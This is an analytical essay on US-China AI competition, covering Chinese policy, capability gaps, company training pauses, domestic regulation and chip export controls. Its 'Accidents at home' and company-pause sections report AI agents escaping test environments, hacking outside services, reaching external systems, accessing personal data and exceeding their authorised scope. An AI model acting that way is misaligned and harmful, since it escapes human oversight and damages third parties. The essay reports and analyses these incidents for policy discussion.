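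Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society but deny that it has neglected AGI as a result. They find that the Chinese state backs several routes to AGI. These include large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired AI, hybrid systems that use brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

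The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. CSET shows that the Chinese state funds AGI research, but a government can fund research for decades without trying to finish first. Several of China's most prominent scientists also reject the approach that American companies have bet on. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think that true AGI must be embodied. If they are right, the two countries are pursuing AGI in different ways, and comparisons of language models could miss a Chinese breakthrough.

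Chinese officials became more openly competitive in 2026. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and has pushed for an AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers.

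The same officials also express fear of the technology. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control. China's cyberspace regulator warned in the 2025 edition of its safety framework that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. According to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of reporting by Newsweek, Chen put the security of the regime first among six risks from AI, because hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages. A government with that fear has a strong reason to build capable AI of its own, even if it has no interest in superintelligence.

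China's leaders have shown no willingness to slow down for safety while they are behind. When Dario Amodei proposed a slower pace in September, the state-run newspaper Global Times saw a "hidden agenda" against China's AI sector. It pointed to his recommendations for keeping advanced chips and know-how from China, which would preserve the American lead.

Scholars and commentators in China often reject the metaphor of a race. Babic and Wong (2026) describe an increasingly multipolar AI world in which countries such as India and Saudi Arabia have their own bargaining power, and they urge the US and Chinese governments to seek common ground. Wong works at the University of Hong Kong. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation.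 Beijing Review is written largely for foreigners, so it is a better guide to how China wants to be seen than to what its leaders are planning.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical explanation. China has a strong industrial base, plenty of industry-specific data and many mid-level engineers, but fewer advanced chips and less capital, so its developers have little reason to bet everything on ever-larger models. This explains China's current behaviour well, but implies that it could change if chips became plentiful or large models came to look like the only route to AGI.

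### How far behind is China?

Several leading Chinese developers have said they want AGI. In June 2026, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek wanted to at least double the size of every department to be a "driving force" in the field. Zhipu, another developer, planned to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on pursuing AGI.

Chinese AI companies such as Zhipu have much less to spend than their American competitors. Liu estimates that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and initial public offering, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. State money could narrow the gap. The state-controlled Bank of China has announced a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI, though this would finance a whole industry rather than a single government crash project.

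Chinese developers mostly admit that they are behind. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be growing, but Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. Executives at the conference where the three spoke blamed limited computing power and American export controls for the gap. American computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times larger than China's.

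Outside measurements also put the United States ahead. Zilan Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score.

A lag of this kind is easy to misread. Many comparisons rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, because Chinese companies release so many of their best systems in that form. But some open-weight models come from other countries, and a Chinese or American developer could keep a stronger model private. The lag also varies by skill. Tests of hacking ability, such as those run by the UK's AI Security Institute, may show a different lag from a general index, and a government worried about cyberattacks would care more about the hacking tests.

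The gap between American and Chinese developers measures their capabilities and is little evidence of what their governments want. A country may trail badly despite trying as hard as it can to win, or stay close by copying others even if it has no interest in winning. The gap does affect how much time the leader can spend on safety. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible.

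Qian doubts that any lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Evidence of an American lead doesn't reassure them, she argues, because they can always point to some other Chinese advantage. She finds that the usual examples have little bearing on who is ahead at the frontier:

- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.
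- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and progress depends increasingly on specialised training data, which China's industry has only begun to produce.

If Qian is right, a bigger lead may improve safety less than the model in *Racing to the Precipice* implies. In that model, a leader that knows how far ahead it is uses its whole lead to take precautions. A leader that never believes it is ahead, or always wants a larger lead, would use much less of it.

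### Is the race an American invention?

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest case against the idea of a superintelligence race. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he writes, and he finds that almost everyone who describes China as such a competitor is in the West. *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper he wrote with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines where the idea came from. It traces how technology companies and their allies used the threat of China to argue for policies including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation.

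Liu's article, which draws on the paper, gives many examples. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, when they were questioning him about Facebook's misuse of personal data. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models claimed that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the government for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal.

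These examples show that the story of a race has been very useful to the people who tell it. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it helps them win government support. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats and stood to gain from doing so. But a company can profit from a true warning, so showing that the race is a fiction also requires evidence about China, which a study of American lobbying can't supply.

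People outside the companies also promoted the idea of a race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the similar idea of an "AI cold war" largely to officials and policy experts who came to treat AI as a matter of national security. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND, which Liu names among the groups that seem to have shaped Biden's China policy. But it is also the main funder of Transformer, which published her criticism.

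Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is strongest when it concerns a race to superintelligence that ends in lasting dominance, because no official Chinese plan or speech described here sets that goal. The claim is weaker for AI rivalry in general, which Chinese leaders now describe in their own words. American officials could learn from Chen's article, without relying on Silicon Valley, that China wants to compete.

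### Signs of change, and what might be hidden

Chinese discussion of superintelligence became more serious towards the end of 2026. In November, an article in the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could lead AI to develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for a slowdown. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

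Chinese companies are also discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the concept "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs, who reports this, has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

It is hard to say whether the prospect of an intelligence explosion makes a race more likely. Leaders who believe in it have more reason to try to build superintelligence first, but also more reason to fear that nobody could control the result. In the payoff tables above, that belief would raise both the value of winning and the shared harm from acceleration.

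Public statements can't establish whether China's leaders intend to race. If they had decided to, they would have good reason to hide it, since an announcement would invite tighter chip controls and perhaps an attack. For security reasons, the government has reportedly told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. That could be an early sign of the secrecy expected in a race, but it is also an ordinary precaution against spying or arrest.

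Physical evidence of a crash programme would be harder to hide, because the programme would need a large share of China's limited supply of advanced chips and other developers would notice the shortage. Rendall and colleagues don't yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. However, the lack of a central project today is only weak evidence about the future, because Beijing or Washington could let private companies do the work and take over the most successful one once superintelligence seemed close.

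### Can belief in a race start one?

If American talk of a race pushed China into one, as Rendall and colleagues fear, it would be an example of Jervis's spiral. American officials would restrict China's access to chips and press their own developers to move faster, then treat the Chinese spending that followed as proof that they had been right.

Part of this has already happened. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and China's response make each other worse. It predicts that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the United States released its Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant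 pointed out that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

If China does race, American rhetoric may not be the decisive cause. China set its goal of AI leadership in 2017, five years before the broad chip controls of October 2022, and rapid progress in AI would have drawn its companies towards AGI anyway. American rhetoric probably has more influence on what kind of contest Chinese leaders think they are in. A government that wants AI for economic growth can tolerate a rival's lead for years, but would find that much harder if the rival kept saying that the winner would dominate the world.

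## How much of the risk can a state reduce without its rivals?

A government can give orders to companies on its own territory, but not to a rival state. It can also pay for safety research and strengthen its defences against the misuse of AI without another state's agreement. These measures could remove much of the danger from accidents and misuse, at least while domestic developers have the most advanced systems. They do far less to reduce the risk that a rival loses control of its own system or uses one to dominate others.

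### Accidents at home

The best-known AI accidents of 2026 happened at American companies and involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and four other services. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

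Anthropic had similar problems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four of the company's models reached external computer systems during safety tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them accessed a person's personal data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner's mistake.

Washington could have required tighter containment in these tests without Beijing's cooperation. Some other governments had less control. Australia, for example, had to deal with a company in an allied country when an Australian government health portal was breached in June. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses that breach among the incidents that OpenAI may have had to report to European regulators.

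None of these incidents is known to have caused great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, though he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

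Rivalry with China might still have contributed by making the companies hurry, but their closest competitors are usually American. Amodei estimates that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Much of the pressure to cut corners therefore comes from companies that one government could slow down together.

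### Companies that slowed down alone

American developers have sometimes slowed down without any promise from China. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, restarted it on 28 August. Smaller-scale training continued.

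OpenAI had also delayed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

Later that month, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

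Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It then delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. At the end of November, this delay was still in effect, while both of OpenAI's training pauses had ended.

These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks, but they give little evidence of whether it could stop for a year. If Anthropic is 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, a six-week delay uses up at most 12% to 23% of that lead, and probably less because other work continues. A complete halt of a year would use up all of it. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, but its shares rose almost 16% on the day Amodei announced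 the delay. That is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little, since Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

The same post objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models in November. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outside checks on OpenAI were also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

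Even a company that wants to slow down may feel limited by its rivals. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its models became too capable for it to control. In November, it introduced a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure. A developer that trained three frontier models a year would wait a total of six to nine months under Amodei's recommendation, but only six weeks under Anthropic's policy.

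### What domestic law can require

A law could keep a company cautious even if its goodwill faded. It could also remove the company's fear of losing to domestic competitors, because they would all face the same rule. Rendall and colleagues accept that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a state, but they think this is much harder between states.

The European Union has the strongest powers of this kind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. However, OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems,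 a service for sharing software, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly to blame.

US states have mostly focused on requiring AI developers to disclose safety information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with it as a transparency measure. Such laws help officials find problems, but a developer that reports a danger could still continue its work.

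Anthropic has proposed a framework for federal law that goes further. It would require qualified outsiders to test models for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons, and would let a government agency block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei compares this to the inspections that aircraft must pass before they fly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

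The main obstacle to federal AI rules in 2026 was Trump's opposition, although VOA reports that he also said the technology needed watching. Rendall and colleagues note that job cuts in early 2025 had already hit most of the federal employees working on AI, including on safety. China had no part in those cuts, and the US government could reverse them without China's help.

Rules at home still leave foreign developers free to take risks. The European rules reach American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, but they would give the Commission little power over a secret project in another country. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides what happens to everyone. In one model, discussed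 later, slowing developers at home can raise global risk.

### Safety research that rivals can use

Safety research is less vulnerable to this problem because other states can use its results. If one state found a reliable way to align advanced AI and published it, Rendall and colleagues expect that others would adopt it, since no government wants to lose control of its own system. The most careful developer could then make everyone safer.

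Amodei has a similar hope for companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods and tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of its practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company that races in order to set a good example also encourages others to race. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that getting others to copy them justifies the extra speed.

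Rivals are also more likely to adopt some kinds of safety research than others. A better way to detect deception would appeal to any developer if it were cheap. A developer afraid of falling behind might not use an equally effective method if it doubled the length of training. A safe system at home would not be a complete defence either, because, as Rendall and colleagues warn, an aligned AI might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

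### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that societies should prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread. The first developer to reach a new capability usually spends a great deal of money, but better algorithms and cheaper computing then reduce the cost until many others can afford to do the same. A government trying to stop this spread would have to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power and eventually watch a very large number of people. Toner thinks this surveillance would be intrusive and the effort would fail anyway.

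She recommends using the time between a capability's first appearance and its widespread availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". For example, if the best models start to make biological attacks easier, governments could tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA and improve their ability to detect outbreaks before cheaper models catch up. These preparations would help against terrorists, criminals or hostile states, whether or not Beijing had agreed to take part. They would also help if an agreement between the great powers later failed.

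The buffer may be too short. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and release their models for anyone to download, some capabilities could become widely available within a year. New vaccines and hospital computer systems can take longer than that. Even simple repairs can be slow to reach users. In October, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software. The software's maintainers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version at the time. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems during its delay, which few hospitals or town councils could afford to do.

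Some researchers hope to develop forms of AI that help defenders more than attackers. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether this is possible. If defence is much slower than attack, governments have a stronger reason to also delay the spread of capabilities, even if they accept that they can't prevent it.

Toner's argument is about misuse and applies much less to the other dangers. Checking DNA orders would not stop a superintelligence that had escaped control, or a state that had already gained a decisive strategic advantage.

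### When "China will not stop" is a good argument

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Rendall and colleagues include the Trump administration among those who cite the risk of losing ground. The argument is sound against some rules but weak against others, depending mainly on how long a rule delays development and what a rival could do in that time.

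A duty to report incidents takes some staff time and should barely affect the pace of research. A security rule can delay research by several weeks and still protect a lead, because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to develop its own. Anthropic delayed its training partly to guard against such theft. The argument that a state may lose its lead by acting alone is much stronger against a long halt, especially if its rival is close behind and has enough chips to catch up.

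Even then, a government has to compare the danger of losing the race with the danger of rushing. Suppose its developers have an 80% chance of building superintelligence before a rival does, and their system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A pause would halve the chance of disaster to 5%, but would reduce their chance of finishing first to 70%. The pause lowers the overall risk unless a rival's victory would have at least a 45% chance of being disastrous, whether through loss of control or domination. If the pause reduced their chance of finishing first to 50%, that threshold would fall to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why "China will not stop" is not enough to rule out a pause. Anyone making that argument also needs to show that a pause would greatly reduce the chance of finishing first, or that a rival's victory would be very dangerous.

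Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. In February 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, he wanted the United States to use export controls to stay two years ahead of China, then spend part of that time on safeguards. By November 2026, he thought that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If Washington had waited for a two-year lead before requiring any safeguards, it would not have required any by then.

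## Can one state hold back another's AI development?

The two-year lead Amodei hoped for depended on export controls, the main way the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by leaving them short of advanced chips. They haven't stopped those developers, because smugglers and rented data centres supply some of the missing computing power, and ideas cross borders more easily than chips. It is less clear that slowing China makes anyone safer.

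### Why chips?

To build frontier AI, a developer needs skilled people, data and a great deal of computing power, or "compute". People can send knowledge and data across borders by email, but the chips that provide compute are physical objects. A leading developer needs hundreds of thousands of them, and very few companies can make the best ones.

Those companies are spread across the United States and several of its allies and partners. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced kind. Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy.

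The United States can't control the chip supply chain alone, but it claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. Under its "foreign direct product rule", a Taiwanese factory may need American permission to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer.

US export controls cover finished chips above certain performance levels, and the machines and memory that China would need to make its own. The US government also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that generally cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. Limits on finished chips affect Chinese developers within months. Limits on machinery work more slowly but may matter more in the long run.

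### Four years of changing rules

American policy has tightened since 2022, but not steadily. The early dates below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, and from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest controls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of all chips with certain advanced features. |
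| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and widens their scope. |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some AI models. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
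| July 2025 | Washington lifts the H20 restrictions. China then restricts H20 imports itself. |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. |
| January 2026 | A new rule lets officials consider H200 licences case by case, where they had previously presumed a refusal. |
| July 2026 | Testimony describes H200 exports to China as "minimal". |
| 19 November 2026 | New limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips take effect. |
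| 20 November 2026 | Bessent says that sales of older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions. |
| 29 November 2026 | White House adviser Kevin Hassett says Washington will tighten controls if it confirms that the most advanced chips have reached China. |

The H200 decision could have changed the balance considerably. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon has linked to China's military.

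Analysts usually measure compute in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including compute rented abroad. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same calculating speed, so the approved sales would have increased that total by roughly a third, and the full request would have more than doubled it.

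Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia describes its shipments as limited, and in November it said it had stopped them even though it had approval. American sales licences are therefore poor evidence of how much compute China has gained.

### How much less computing power does China have?

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips made in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

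Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by CFR, the think tank Froman leads, reached a similar conclusion using assumptions that favoured Huawei. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia was growing faster.

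Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese chips tended to have many defects and that developers had divided the supply among themselves. Both problems make it harder to train a very large model, because training one requires many chips to work together reliably for weeks.

The Chinese executives quoted earlier blamed the gap with American companies on export controls and a lack of compute. Chinese analysts give a more mixed account. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Tao (2026) quotes the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time". Xiang cites the cost of large training clusters and China's lack of the most advanced lithography machines. But he thinks China could match or beat the United States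 at making useful AI cheap and widely available.

Other analysts Tao quotes say Huawei's chips can already handle many inference tasks (running trained models). If so, the controls mainly affect the training of frontier models and do less to hold back the spread of AI through factories and offices, the focus of most of Beijing's published plans.

It is hard to know how much of the compute gap the controls caused. Chinese AI companies have less money to spend on chips, since the six largest earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese government has also kept out some chips that the US was willing to sell. The clearest evidence that the controls have an effect comes from the limits on machinery and memory, because Chinese companies badly want these goods and can't yet make good enough versions themselves.

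### Smugglers and rented computers

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. Its 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. The researchers discount some allegations as false or exaggerated, then add an allowance for undetected smuggling. They assume that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion, but say the true rate could be from 10% to 80%. The other method multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents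 and the second about 700,000.

Earlier estimates were lower but had similarly wide ranges. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

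The most disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to news reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

Chinese companies have also been able to get round the controls legally by renting chips in other countries. The November 2026 rule was meant to close this gap. American suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which is tiny by frontier AI standards. Suppliers also need a licence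 for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion.

The rule has weaknesses. It applies when a supplier knows how a data centre will use the chips, so a Chinese customer might hide behind a shell company. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the stated penalty if they don't is the loss of future supplies. A Chinese developer could also rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres, which would be good enough for running models but much less useful for training a large one.

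### What chip controls can't hold back

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This may be partly because several competing American developers split the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. It is also because a country short of chips can still learn from one that has plenty.

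Much of the knowledge about how to develop AI is public. Researchers publish their methods, and some companies release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns during training and needs to run. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of the original training without paying for it. Export controls on chips do not prevent this, and restricting publication would also slow the spread of safety research.

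Spies could also steal model weights that a developer had kept private. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export some model weights, but the Trump administration never enforced that requirement and formally removed it in November 2026. The requirement would not have stopped theft anyway. The main defence is good security at the developer. Chip controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, because running many copies of it also takes a lot of compute.

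In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which requires no break-in. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. Chinese officials have rejected American accusations of this kind as groundless. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, so its evidence is worth taking seriously, but it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on China.

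Nobody has shown publicly how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The technique helps a follower catch up but is much less useful for overtaking, because a company in the lead has no stronger model to copy. American companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are. Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation and tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027.

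### Keeping the controls in place

An export control works only if officials enforce it, and the Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. In November 2026, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, as Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports.

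Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, and American agents can't inspect data centres in Malaysia or Singapore without those governments' help. Both governments say they are investigating possible diversion of chips. Malaysia has said it won't let anyone use the country to get around export controls, but it also wants investment in data centres.

Allies' interests can conflict with a state's efforts to hold back a rival. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from foreign governments and industry. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that some US senators now want to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If the Dutch company ASML kept selling chipmaking machines that American companies could not, the controls would cost American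 firms money without holding China back. The November rule could also cause friction with Israel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that some Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption because the rule excludes them from a category of trusted companies.

A great deal of money is also at stake. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion and has lobbied for years to sell to it. He resigned in November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she did, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, thinks the scandal prompted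 the new rule on remote access. If he is right, the timing had little to do with any new assessment of the danger from Chinese AI.

Some AI companies also have a commercial interest in tighter controls. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that leading AI companies support the controls partly to protect themselves from competition. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment altogether, and his company, Anthropic, would gain if its Chinese competitors had less compute.

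Trade talks also put pressure on chip controls. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce. He said some in his administration favored a friendlier approach and others a more confrontational one, and that he understood both. A government that treats chip controls as part of a trade bargain may relax them in return for something unrelated to AI, leaving it with less to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint on AI.

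### Time for safety or a stronger rival?

Supporters say the controls give the United States more time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the American lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained". But a lead protects against loss of control over AI only if American developers slow down, and no federal law requires that. If they build faster instead, the controls mainly reduce the danger of Chinese domination.

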